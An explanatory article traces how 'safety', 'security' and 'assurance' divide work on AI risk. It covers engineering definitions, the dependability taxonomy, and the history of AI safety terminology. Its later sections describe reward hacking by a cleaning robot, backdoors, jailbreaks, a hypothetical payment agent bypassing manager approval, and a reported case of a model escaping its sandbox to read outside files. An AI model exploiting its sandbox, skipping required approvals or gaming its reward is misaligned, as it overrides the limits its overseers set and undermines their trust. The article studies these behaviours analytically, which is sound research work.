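# How the words safety, security and assurance divide work on AI risk

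## What do safety, security and assurance mean in engineering?

Safety, security and assurance are long-standing concerns of engineering, and people who work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed all three words to name what they do. Engineers use the words more narrowly than people do in everyday English, where a safe neighbourhood is much the same as a secure one. In engineering, safety is about the harm a system may cause. Security is about protecting things from people who would attack or abuse them, and assurance is about how good the reasons are for believing a claim about a system.

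Even among engineers, the meanings vary. In *The SEMA referential framework*, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) compared definitions of "safety" and "security" in three industries (the power grid, nuclear power generation, and telecommunications and data networks) and found inconsistencies and overlaps. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), whose background is in engineering critical systems such as flight controls, write that different communities also understand "hazard", "risk", "confidence" and "model" differently.

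### Safety, hazard and risk

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish Guide 51 for committees that write safety standards. The guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Both definitions appear in *此安全非彼安全* (Zhao, 2026), a proposal for Chinese engineers, who have a single word for safety and security.

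Older textbook definitions were more absolute. Notes by Johnson, at the University of Glasgow, quote Storey's description of a safe system as one that "will not endanger human life or the environment" and Leveson's definition of safety as "freedom from accidents or losses". Johnson questions both, because "endanger" may be subjective and a definition built on accidents leaves out incidents. Guide 51 avoids some of these problems by allowing that a safe system still carries risk, but someone must then decide which risks are "tolerable", and that can't be calculated from the physics of the machine. Bloomfield and Rushby treat it as a social and political question, and observe that societies seem to accept deaths on the road more readily than deaths in aircraft or trains.

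Risk is the only term here with a mathematical definition. The book chapter *Definitions and Terminology* traces the idea to a 1711 paper by the mathematician Abraham De Moivre, who treated risk as an expected value. If a system can go wrong in several ways, and way *i* has probability *pᵢ* and does harm of size *sᵢ*, the risk is the sum of the products *pᵢ × sᵢ*. A boiler with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill two people has an expected harm of 0.002 deaths a year. A plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing 200 people has the same expected harm, though many regulators would worry much more about the plant. Guide 51's looser word, "combination", allows the plant to be rated the greater risk.

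A hazard is a condition of a system that can lead to harm, whether or not anyone intends the harm. A kettle of boiling water is much less of a hazard at the back of a worktop than with its cord hanging over the edge, within a toddler's reach. Engineers therefore look for hazards in the system and its surroundings together. For the same reason, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies airplanes, engines and propellers but never software on its own. Their example of a hazard is an aircraft whose nose drops without a command from the pilot.

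Once engineers have a list of hazards, they write safety requirements meant to remove or reduce each one and check that the requirements cover the list. They then repeat the process, because a remedy can introduce hazards of its own. If they add a fire suppression system to an aircraft's electronics bay, they have to work out what happens when that system fails. Most of the difficulty lies in this early work. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident came from a failure to check the finished system against its safety requirements; the accidents came from requirements that missed something. Before the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with what a fault in a single sensor could do. Safety therefore differs from reliability, because a part can meet its specification every time and still kill people if the specification is wrong.

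### Security, threat and vulnerability

The best-known definition of security covers only information. According to Zhao, the standard ISO/IEC 27000 defines information security as the preservation of confidentiality, integrity and availability. For a hospital's patient records, confidentiality means that only authorized people can read them, integrity means that nobody has improperly altered them, and availability means that a doctor can open them when a patient arrives.

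That definition doesn't require an attacker, since a burst pipe in the server room can make records unavailable just as a criminal can. In ordinary use, though, security means protecting systems, data and other assets against deliberate attack, abuse or unauthorised use. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) breaks a security problem into an asset that has value, an adversary who intends harm, and a vulnerability, a weakness that the adversary can exploit.

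A vulnerability often begins as an innocent mistake. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of an unchecked buffer, where a programmer forgot to make the software check how much data was coming in. An intruder can later attack the system by deliberately sending too much data, but the attack succeeds only because of the programmer's mistake.

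"Threat" has the least settled meaning of these words. Security engineers generally mean a person or group with the ability and the wish to do damage. Avižienis and colleagues use the word for anything that endangers correct service, including faults, errors and failures, whether or not anyone intends harm. In either usage, a threat model is a statement of what could cause harm, with what abilities and aims, and what is to be protected. In a more disciplined version, nuclear engineers design a plant to withstand the worst event they judge credible, such as the largest credible tsunami, and apply the same idea to attackers under the name "design basis threat".

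### Two tests, and where they disagree

When people want to tell safety from security they usually reach for one of two tests, sometimes without noticing which.

Under the intent test, accidents belong to safety and attacks belong to security. Alan Burns, John McDermid and John Dobson classified events by intention in 1992, and the conference abstract *Safety and Security* attributes the same view to several other scholars. Lin and colleagues also adopt it, and they use an example to show why intent matters to an engineer. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. To catch errors, she adds a checksum, a short number that anyone can compute from the message by a public rule. Bob computes it again at his end, and if noise has changed the message, the two numbers will almost certainly differ. An attacker, Eve, might make the same change to the message that noise would, but she can also compute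 a fresh checksum for the altered version, so Bob notices nothing. To defend against Eve, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key that only she and Bob hold.

The direction test distinguishes safety from security by which way the harm runs, regardless of motive. Bloomfield and Rushby write that in classical usage for critical systems, safety concerns the system's harmful impact on its environment, and security concerns the environment's harmful impact on the system. The environment is everything outside the system's boundary, including people. Zhao finds this distinction useful for showing the direction of harm, but does not consider it a complete definition.

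The tests look at different things, so they can be combined. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet's SEMA framework, short for system, environment, malicious and accidental, is meant to make such hidden differences explicit. A car can illustrate all four combinations.

| | The car harms its surroundings | The surroundings harm the car |
|---|---|---|
| **By accident** | Worn brakes fail and the car hits a pedestrian. *Intent test: safety. Direction test: safety.* | Hail cracks the windscreen. *Intent test: safety. Direction test: security.* |
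| **On purpose** | A driver runs somebody down in a perfectly sound car. *Intent test: security. Direction test: safety.* | A thief forces the lock and takes the car. *Intent test: security. Direction test: security.* |

The brakes and the thief are easy to classify. Hardly anyone would call the hailstorm a security problem, though the direction test makes it one. Few people apply the test literally, because they also assume that security involves an attacker. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say that security needs a description of the "threat actors", and Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, write of protecting a system from "malicious external actors". Still, weather and attacks are physically alike in some ways. Avižienis and colleagues compare an intruder who finds a hole in a system's defences with radiation that gets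 in where the shielding is missing.

A driver who uses a car to murder people is harder to classify. Judged by the direction of harm, this is a safety problem, because the car harms people around it, but a safety engineer would find nothing in the car to repair. Judged by intent, it is a security problem, because the driver means to do harm, but the locks and immobiliser are designed to keep out people without a key, and this driver has one. In practice, the police and the city engineers who put bollards along the pavement deal with such cases. Harm that a person does with a system nobody has broken into or damaged is usually called misuse.

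Both tests also leave some cases unclear. The intent test depends on whose intention counts and what they intended. A plant operator may deliberately break a procedure to handle an unforeseen situation, without realising that this could cause damage. Avižienis and colleagues class such an act as deliberate but not malicious, a possibility that a choice between accident and attack leaves out. The direction test depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If an airbag injures a passenger, the car has harmed its environment if passengers count as part of its surroundings, but no harm has crossed the boundary if the system includes everyone in the car.

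Some events fall into both categories in turn. If a hacker gets into a train's controls and the brakes stop working, the environment has harmed the system, and the system then harms the environment. Qi and colleagues describe this as a chain that begins with a security failure and ends in harm that falls under safety. British government guidance on protecting safety-critical systems has the slogan "if it's not secure it's not safe". This is true of the train, but a security failure doesn't always lead to physical harm. Someone who copies a hospital's records may breach confidentiality without physically hurting any patient.

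### Dependability: one scheme for both

Computer scientists had by then spent decades on a vocabulary that would hold safety and security together. A joint committee on fault-tolerant computing began the work in 1980. A book of 1992 brought in security and deliberate, malicious faults, and the 2004 paper by Avižienis and colleagues gives the version that engineers still cite. Their umbrella term is dependability, the ability of a system to deliver service that its users can justifiably trust. It has five attributes:

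- availability, or readiness to give correct service
- reliability, or continuity of correct service
- safety, or the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment
- integrity, or the absence of improper alterations
- maintainability, or the ability to undergo repair and change

Security combines availability and integrity from this list with confidentiality, and it defines the first two more narrowly. Availability means availability for authorised actions, and integrity means freedom from *unauthorised* alteration. In this scheme, safety is a kind of outcome and security is a set of three properties, so they are different sorts of thing rather than opposites.

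Avižienis and colleagues treat the causes of failure separately. A fault causes an error, which is a wrong state inside the system, and a failure happens when the error reaches the outside and makes the service incorrect. Many errors never get that far. The taxonomy sorts faults by eight two-way criteria, including whether the fault arose inside or outside the system, whether nature or a human caused it, and whether it was malicious. These give 2⁸ = 256 combinations, of which Avižienis and colleagues judge 31 likely. In one of their examples, an attacker heats a computer's memory with a hairdryer until it makes errors that let him past the software's protections. That fault is external, human-made, malicious and in the hardware.

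This resolves much of the conflict between the two tests. Malice describes the cause and catastrophe describes the result, so if somebody tampers with a hospital's drug pump and a patient dies, the event is both a malicious fault and a failure of safety. The murderous driver still fits badly. Avižienis and colleagues define a failure as a departure from correct service, but the car steered and accelerated as its user wished, so the consequence was catastrophic without any failure.

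### When the two aims pull apart

Security can also be an obstacle to safety. The back door of a shop needs a strong lock that only a few people can open, to keep burglars out at night. But in a fire, everyone inside must be able to get through that door at once, in the dark, without a key. The common solution is a bar on the inside that opens the door when pushed, while the outside stays locked. However, a thief who hides in the shop until closing time can also use the bar to open the door.

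The designer of an electric lock has to choose whether it opens or stays shut when the power fails. A lock that opens is called "fail-safe", and one that stays shut is called "fail-secure". Software poses similar problems. Zhao mentions emergency maintenance passwords and remote diagnostic links, which let someone step in quickly when a machine malfunctions but also give an attacker a way in. There is no general rule for settling these conflicts. For a door, the choice depends on what it is for, who is behind it, and whether it would be worse for it to open or stay shut at the wrong time.

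### Assurance

Safety and security are properties of a system, whereas assurance concerns what people are entitled to believe about it. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, quoted in *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. Engineers also use the word for the work of producing the evidence and argument that support a claim. When the claim is that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, the written result is a safety case. Engineers can write similar cases for claims about security or anything else that matters to a buyer.

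Stroud's example is the certificate from the MOT, Britain's periodic roadworthiness test. In April 2026 an inspector passed a car, noted a nail in one tyre and a cracked lamp unit, and issued a certificate valid for about a year. The certificate gave the owner, the police and a possible buyer a reason to believe that the car was roadworthy on the day of the test, but it did not make the car any safer. It gave them no reason to believe that the locks would stop a thief, because it doesn't cover them. A car can also be sound when its owner has lost every record of its upkeep, in which case the car is safe but there is very little assurance that it is.

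Bloomfield and Rushby want an assurance case to judge separately how safe the system is and how confident anyone can be in that assessment. The safety judgment might be that the probability of critical failure is below 10⁻⁹ per hour. Confidence in that judgment might be 95%, which means expecting to be wrong one time in twenty. Either can change without the other. Suppose an engineer adds a backup component developed by a separate team, and each component fails once in 1,000 uses. If the failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million uses. But the two teams may misunderstand the same requirement in the same way, so the engineer can't assume independence. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the backup probably makes the system a good deal safer without adding nearly as much to anyone's confidence in a particular figure.

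Because assurance is about claims, a fact from one field can defeat a claim in the other. Zhao describes a safety case for an automated vehicle, which includes the claim that every hazardous scenario on the list has a countermeasure. An attacker who can bypass the signature check on software updates could install a version that changes how the vehicle perceives the road. This security flaw defeats the safety claim, but a reviewer who checked only whether the list of hazards was complete might never ask about the signatures.

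## How did the three words come to name separate groups in AI?

AI researchers took the words "safety", "security" and "assurance" from several sources. Most of the AI systems that worry them are built with machine learning, in which a program learns from examples instead of following written rules. As Qi and colleagues observe, work on the safety of these systems developed separately from work on their security, and even "safety" had more than one source.

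### Before 2016

Some of the people who now say "AI safety" started by asking what would happen if a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, pursued a badly chosen goal. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the question to a wide public, and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California studied it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) still described this work as an "emerging field". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most things a person can.

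Security researchers, meanwhile, were learning to break machine-learning systems. An attacker can change a picture too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make an image classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. BIFOLD's *Security of Machine Learning*, a seminar proposal from a Berlin research institute, says that powerful attacks on mainstream learning algorithms date from the early 2010s and that nobody has a comprehensive theory of how to secure these systems. These researchers associated with other security specialists. In 2019 the organisers of the *Workshop on the Security and Privacy of Machine Learning* at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, wanted to bring together experts in machine learning, security and privacy. They gave public safety as one reason for the work but did not mention AI safety researchers among the experts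 they wanted.

Safety engineers had decades of methods, but these didn't transfer easily to machine learning. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), software safety engineering relies on people having explicitly programmed the logic that controls a system. A machine-learning system instead learns that logic from data and stores it in a vast set of numbers, called weights, that nobody can read as they would read a program. By 2020 researchers in dependability, the field whose vocabulary came from Avižienis and colleagues, had their own workshop on the problem, the DSN Workshop on Dependable and Secure Machine Learning. One of its aims was to find out whether machine-learning systems could meet the requirements for safety-critical systems.

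Online platforms use "safety" in another sense. Their "trust and safety" teams deal with what users do to one another, such as harassment, fraud and hate speech. Tests of chatbots later used similar categories for things a model should not say. The overlap is the main evidence of a connection, and it is hard to establish how much came directly from the platform teams.

### Accidents and a cleaning robot

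Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned some of the worries about badly chosen goals into problems that machine-learning researchers could experiment on. They limited themselves to accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from the poor design of an AI system. Their running example is a robot that cleans an office, and it could go wrong in five ways:

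- **Side effects:** it knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking:** it earns a reward for an office free of visible mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** it should throw out sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can't ask somebody about every object.
- **Safe exploration:** it tries out ways of mopping, and one of them is to put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
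- **Distributional shift:** it learned to clean in one kind of building and uses the same methods in another, where they are dangerous.

Side effects and reward hacking arise when the designer has given the robot the wrong objective. Oversight is a problem when the designer can recognise good behaviour but can't practically check it often. Problems with exploration and distributional shift arise from what the robot has or hasn't learned, even though its objective is right.

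Nobody in these examples means any harm, so the paper follows the intent test and excludes attacks. Amodei and colleagues listed attacks among related problems, alongside privacy, fairness, transparency and economic policy. In a footnote, they also separated security from abuse. They classed fooling a face recognition system as a security problem because the criminal is attacking somebody else's legitimate system. If the criminal controls the AI, for example by training a "smart hacker" program to break into a website, they called it abuse, which most people would now call misuse. They wrote that they strongly supported work on all these problems, and they headed the list "Related Problems in Safety", so they seem to have been limiting one paper rather than defining a field. Others drew the same limit. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, for example, covers failures of design,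 specification and behaviour, but leaves out malicious or careless use of a system that works correctly.

Amodei and colleagues also described related research communities. Engineers who work on systems that combine software with machinery had mathematically verified the collision avoidance system for US aircraft, but such proofs are often not feasible for modern machine learning. The "futurist community" around superintelligence had discussed some of the five problems, but at a more philosophical level and with little attention to existing systems.

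In all five problems, the failure lies somewhere in the technical design. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, tested that assumption by finding a real case for each of three categories and looking for difficulties that the scheme doesn't address. Qi and colleagues count Raji and Dobbe among those who want AI safety to cover a system's social setting as well as its engineering.

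### Why "safety"? One participant's reading

By 2016, according to Amodei and colleagues in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, people often said "AI safety" in public discussions when they meant reducing the risk of accidents. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, the AI researcher David Krueger traces this use to the community worried about human extinction, to which he has long belonged. In his view, its members adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to try to make their concern respectable, by widening it to include things like stopping self-driving cars from crashing. He gives *Concrete Problems* as an example.

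This is Krueger's interpretation of other people's motives, though he knew the community from inside. The 2016 paper is consistent with it. Amodei and colleagues wrote that people can discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligence, and they hoped that work on practical problems would help with both short-term and long-term risks. But they gave a different reason for leaving the extreme scenarios aside: discussions of them tend to be speculative and imprecise. The paper would have been much the same if they had simply wanted problems they could test.

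Whatever the motive, the wider meaning stuck, and some of the people worried about extinction then needed another word. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, distinguished "existential safety", which concerns the survival of humanity, from the safety of the AI systems then in use, which they thought too limited to threaten humanity. A technique that made those systems safe might also work on more powerful ones, or it might fail on them and leave people with a false sense of security. Krueger now says that people popularised "existential safety" to resist this dilution of "AI safety". He recalls that when he joined the British government's AI Safety Institute as a research director, his fellow director Yarin Gal called himself an AI safety researcher but not an existential safety researcher.

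"Alignment" was another alternative, which some preferred because "safety" seemed to name only part of the task. The forum post *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* complains that people hear "AI safety" and imagine that a safe but useless AI would count as success. The meaning of "alignment" then changed too. After OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, researchers needed ways to make such models follow instructions. Krueger recounts in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that many of them began to use "alignment" for getting a model to do what people want. He writes that he recently met a researcher who did "just" alignment, "not that crazy safety stuff", and suspects that the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

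### Attackers join the safety agenda

AI safety soon covered more than accidents. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presented a set of simple test environments for AI agents and included robustness against adversaries among the safety problems. In 2018 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, started a safety research blog. Its first post, by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, divided technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance (*New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*).

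Some AI researchers therefore came to treat assurance as a branch of safety, and their meaning of the word differed considerably from the engineers'. In 2019 the organisers of a workshop at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, adopted DeepMind's three headings. Krakovna's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019) explains assurance as monitoring and controlling what a system does, and lists interpretability, monitoring, privacy and interruptibility under it. Interpretability research examines what goes on inside a model, so it can give people grounds for believing a claim about the model. Interruptibility is useful because it lets people switch the model off, but it gives them no grounds for believing that they won't need to. Krueger's "assurance problem", which is whether people who have tried to align an AI can tell if they succeeded, is closer to the engineers' sense.

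Krakovna and her fellow organisers of the ICLR workshop *Safe Machine Learning* wanted to bring short-term and long-term safety research together, and they also invited researchers in security, fairness and formal verification. The most common subject was adversarial examples, which security researchers had developed. It accounted for 14 of the 35 accepted papers, while only 5 were about long-term safety or alignment. The panellists saw a technical reason for the overlap. When a system games its reward, it has in effect found an adversarial example for the reward function, an input that scores well but shouldn't. They also cautioned that solutions to short-term problems might not be general enough for the long-term ones.

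An ICLR workshop held on 7 May 2021, *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems*, was a more explicit attempt to join the groups. Its organisers wrote that security researchers study worst-case attacks, while safety researchers study constraints a system must satisfy, such as that a self-driving car must not hit pedestrians. They asked for more work across the two communities and called the workshop one of the "first attempts" to bridge them, though the 2019 workshop arguably did so earlier. Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned with advanced AI, recommended a $3,000 grant for the 2021 workshop.

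Even so, the programme was lopsided. Judging by their titles, most of the roughly fifty papers on the schedule concern attacks, poisoned data and defences, while three concern safe exploration, safe reinforcement learning or moral behaviour. The organisers' *Call for Papers* had invited work on "futuristic concerns about AI safety", a phrase that people with those concerns probably would not have chosen. But the meeting did bring in people who kept working on the connection. Xiangyu Qi, who presented a paper there on planting hidden flaws in neural networks, later led the study by Qi and colleagues.

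### Security inside safety

A few months after the workshop, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini et al., 2021) placed a large part of security within safety. Two of its four authors, Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman, had co-written *Concrete Problems*, and a third, Nicholas Carlini, was well known for his attacks on neural networks. The four described it as a revised and expanded collection of problems, with five years of hindsight.

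Their definition of safety research no longer depends on accidents. It covers machine-learning research that aims to make the technology's adoption more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and rare but severe ones. They divide the work into robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (finding them), alignment (steering the system) and systemic safety (reducing dangers in the setting where people use it). Adversaries come under robustness and cyberattacks under systemic safety. Monitoring includes malicious use and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training. For example, a face recognition system with a backdoor might control a building's door perfectly until somebody arrives wearing a particular piece of jewellery, and then let that person in.

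Hendrycks and colleagues give practical reasons for this. An attacker might take over an AI system through a flaw in the ordinary software around it, and a model too dangerous to spread has to run on secure computers. They also develop the 2019 panel's point about rewards. If one neural network scores the behaviour of another, and training pushes the second network towards high scores, the second network can find and exploit any mistake in the scoring, as an attacker would. The scoring network therefore needs the same kind of robustness as a system under attack, even though nobody involved is malicious. If that is right, the intent test may still be a good way to classify incidents, but it is a poor way to divide up research.

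### Safety inside security

Joseph Thacker's *AI Security Has Serious Terminology Issues* (2023) instead uses "AI security" as the overarching term. Thacker lists AI alignment and AI safety under it. He defines alignment as "Prevent AI from killing us" and safety as preventing a model from being racist or saying harmful things, such as how to make a bomb. He adds "trust and bias" in brackets after "safety", and his definition is close to the trust-and-safety sense. He also proposes narrower names for protecting applications, models and software projects from attack.

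The three schemes classify the same cases differently:

| | Amodei and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | Thacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot breaks a vase to save time | Safety | Safety, under alignment | No obvious place |
| Somebody poisons the data a model learns from | Security, a related problem | Safety, under monitoring | Security of models |
| Somebody asks a chatbot how to make a bomb | Abuse, a related problem | Safety, under monitoring | Safety, within security |
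| A superintelligent AI pursues a badly chosen goal and kills people | Safety | Safety, under alignment | Alignment, within security |

Thacker's reasons are practical. Without clear names, he writes, learners can't find the subject, applicants can't tell what a job involves, and people join the wrong online community. He doesn't explain why alignment should be a kind of security. That would be hard to do, because security usually means protection against attackers, and an AI with a badly chosen goal could kill people without any attacker. His post is better evidence of how some security practitioners use these terms than of how the problems relate.

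Hendrycks and colleagues argue that security is part of safety, but their argument supports only the weaker claim that safety often depends on security. Their scheme also leaves out some security problems. They treat privacy as a related field outside its scope, although a thief who extracts confidential records from a model has breached the model's security. Qi and colleagues cite a third position, held by Heidy Khlaaf, which treats alignment, system safety and security as separate.

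The choice of word can affect what a law covers. Qi and colleagues imagine academics who call for "AI safety" regulation and assume the term includes security. Officials who are used to treating the two separately could then write rules that leave security out, and neither side would notice the misunderstanding.

### Has "safety" crept?

Counting attacks as a safety problem widened the range of causes that safety covers. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the range of harms has widened too. They take the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it to describe how words for harm gradually broaden in meaning. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by a child against a weaker child. People later applied the word to adults at work and to messages online, which Haslam calls horizontal creep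 because the word now covers new kinds of cases. They also applied it to single or unintentional acts, which he calls vertical creep because the word now covers milder cases.

To measure any such change in "safety", Fearnley and Habli start from a definition in safety science, the research field behind safety engineering. Like Guide 51's, it describes safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and it covers only harm to human health, property or the environment. Harm to health means death, physical injury or severe psychological damage. They choose this definition because many writers see AI safety as an extension of safety science, because international standards such as IEC 61508 (for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems) use it, and because people in the field broadly agree on what it means.

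Fearnley and Habli find creep in both directions from this baseline. Horizontally, "safety" has come to include human extinction and injustice, such as biased hiring software or damage to democracy. They cite the British AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, which counted discrimination and influence on democracy as relevant to safety. Vertically, the word has extended down from trauma to everyday wellbeing, and some researchers now want safety tests for chatbots to cover users' emotional state. They think AI is a large part of the cause, because a chatbot that holds personal conversations with millions of people can do kinds of harm that a nuclear power station can't.

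They decline to say whether the change is good or bad overall, but they name two benefits. People who manage risks may consider more risks and how those risks interact. And once "safety" can mean many things, whoever writes a safety case has to specify which harms it covers and for whom. The second benefit seems less certain, since a developer could instead leave those details vague.

One problem is that the word safety is overloaded. After the British government's AI summit in 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "Pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and Habli also describe a field split into factions. Some researchers on safe and responsible AI don't want to be associated with the movements that promote work on extinction risk, such as effective altruism, and some question whether the "AI safety" community contributes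 much at all. The looseness of the word also makes it easier for developers to present general improvements in a model's abilities as advances in safety, a practice called "safetywashing".

Whether a harm counts as a safety failure depends on how safety is defined. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge that theirs is a dominant definition in safety science but not the only one. Avižienis and colleagues, for example, count only catastrophic consequences, so human extinction would be the clearest possible failure of safety and a user's low mood would not count. Even under Fearnley and Habli's own definition, extinction is harm to human health on the largest scale. They reply that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and of the capacity to create value and meaning, which goes beyond physical harm.

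Calling this creep is also difficult because Haslam followed the same words over several decades, whereas Fearnley and Habli, as they note themselves, are partly comparing safety in general with AI safety. The people who began with superintelligence were worried about extinction from the start, so they didn't get there by stretching the engineering definition. In Krueger's account, "safety" widened in the opposite direction, from human extinction to car crashes.

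## How do safety and security researchers differ in what they guard against and how they test it?

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a model that can take actions as well as answer questions, to pay its suppliers. The agent might misread a decimal point and pay £10,000 for a £1,000 order. A fraudster might trick it into paying for goods that never existed. Or, because its training rewarded clearing bills quickly, the agent might bypass the step where a manager approves large payments. The company loses money whether the cause is an accident, an attacker or a model pursuing an aim nobody intended. Engineers developed most of their older methods to guard against accidents and attackers.

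### Why a misaligned model fits neither tradition

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) divides accidents into two kinds. Hardware mostly fails at random, as when radiation makes a part malfunction, and engineers can measure how often this happens. Software fails systematically because of a mistake in the design, and the same conditions will cause the failure again until somebody changes the design. Neither kind of fault adapts to the safeguards against it.

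If one approach fails, a fraudster can try another. He can also pick the weakest part of the system, which may be an ordinary password that has nothing to do with AI. Security engineers therefore start by considering his skills, resources and aims, and try to keep him out or limit what he can reach.

A misaligned model can have some of the fraudster's skill and persistence. It can plan, try several routes and perhaps conceal what it is doing. But it is also part of the system the company wants to protect, and it was given access to the bank account on purpose, so locking it out would stop the payments it is there to make. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the AI model Claude Opus 5 and its tests, names three conditions that make misalignment dangerous: people rely heavily on the system, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least a moderate ability to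 pursue goals on its own and hide this from its overseers. The first two conditions also make an agent useful.

The usual security terms fit awkwardly when the agent itself is misaligned. Lin and colleagues' asset, adversary and vulnerability are separate things when a fraudster attacks, but a misaligned model is a valuable asset that also behaves like the adversary, and its own training is the vulnerability. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, write that "the software itself is presented as the adversary", and suggest a parallel with insider threats, such as a dishonest employee.

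The parallel is useful up to a point. Many companies don't let one clerk both request and approve a payment, which helps guard against both dishonesty and carelessness. But this rule depends on the second clerk judging independently. If copies of one model request and approve the payments, they may share a flaw, much as Bloomfield and Rushby's two engineering teams might misread the same requirement. A dishonest clerk also brings his motives to the job, whereas a model's aims come from its training, so a safety engineer could fairly call harmful aims a design fault.

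One real example comes from external testing, in which Claude Mythos 5.1 exploited a vulnerability in its sandbox, an enclosure meant to isolate a model from other systems, and read files outside it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, rates the incident's severity as low. Nobody had attacked the sandbox from outside, and it isn't obvious that any part of the model had broken. In September 2025, Sinha and colleagues wrote that misaligned systems seemed to pose very little risk or showed misalignment only in artificial scenarios. A year later, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

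Khlaaf has a more basic objection to treating alignment as safety. To align a system is to make it do what somebody intends, which engineers would call meeting a requirement, and a system can meet its requirements and still hurt people. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a self-driving car is required to get into the right lane for its turn. The safety requirement is that it doesn't cross a lane boundary if this would force other road users to brake, speed up or swerve too sharply. A perfectly aligned payment agent could likewise do a lot of harm if the company intended to cheat its suppliers. This is a good reason not to treat alignment as sufficient for safety, but safety engineers still have to consider misaligned models, because Khlaaf's own definition of safety covers harm from a system that tries and fails to do what was intended.

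### Qi and colleagues' four dimensions

Qi and colleagues compare the safety and security traditions by what they protect, who or what they protect it from, how they frame the problem, and how institutions govern it.

Safety and security researchers differ first in what they protect, which is the direction test again. This difference helps to explain a dispute about jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safety training. Critics of jailbreak research pointed out that a jailbroken model's advice on building a bomb was too naive to use, so the hazard was small. Qi and colleagues answered that security researchers consider the guardrail worth protecting in itself, and count any break as a failure whatever the model then produces. They also expected the hazards to grow with the models' abilities, and that expectation has held up well. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully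 help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's method for rating jailbreaks now includes both concerns. It covers how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond his existing tools and how many tasks it works on, as well as how easily he could find it and turn it into an attack.

The second dimension, the threat model, separates accidents from attacks, as the intent test does. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that some cases are hard to classify, because some people give a chatbot hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun. They also warn against dismissing a safeguard because an attacker can get round it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may prevent a great deal of accidental harm even if it fails against a determined attacker, so they recommend judging it separately against accidents and attacks.

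The third dimension, problem framing, is whether researchers treat failure as something that happens at a certain rate or as something an opponent tries to cause. This dimension affects testing the most, and the filter example below illustrates it.

Governance also differs. In aviation, safety work means enforcing standards for aircraft and procedures for flying them, while security work means screening passengers and reinforcing cockpit doors. The two need different expertise, and work on one doesn't automatically cover the other. The US Food and Drug Administration already had a risk management framework for medical devices, but in 2014 it had to issue guidance to make sure manufacturers considered cybersecurity. When the United States considered helping other countries with nuclear safety and security, it also often found the safety technology easier to share, because details about security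 could expose its own weak points.

Liability may depend on the same distinction. Under American law, a company that built no guardrails might be liable if its model failed and hurt someone. If the company followed best practice and a user deliberately bypassed the guardrails, a court might decide that the user's act broke the causal link between the company and the harm. Qi and colleagues call this area of law murky, and there is no settled best practice against such attacks by which to judge a company. If they are right about the law, a developer could have a financial reason to describe a failure as an attack.

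### The stricter line drawn by Lin and colleagues

Lin and colleagues want one test, which is intent. They define AI safety as the property of avoiding *unintended* harmful outcomes, and AI security as resilience against *intentional* attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. It doesn't matter for the classification who or what suffers the harm. Qi and colleagues give weight to both the threat and the thing that needs protection, so the two papers lead to different answers in some cases:

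| Case | Qi and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a patient wrong medical advice | Safety | Safety |
| A model pursues an unintended aim | Safety | Safety |
| Somebody poisons a model's training data | Security | Security |
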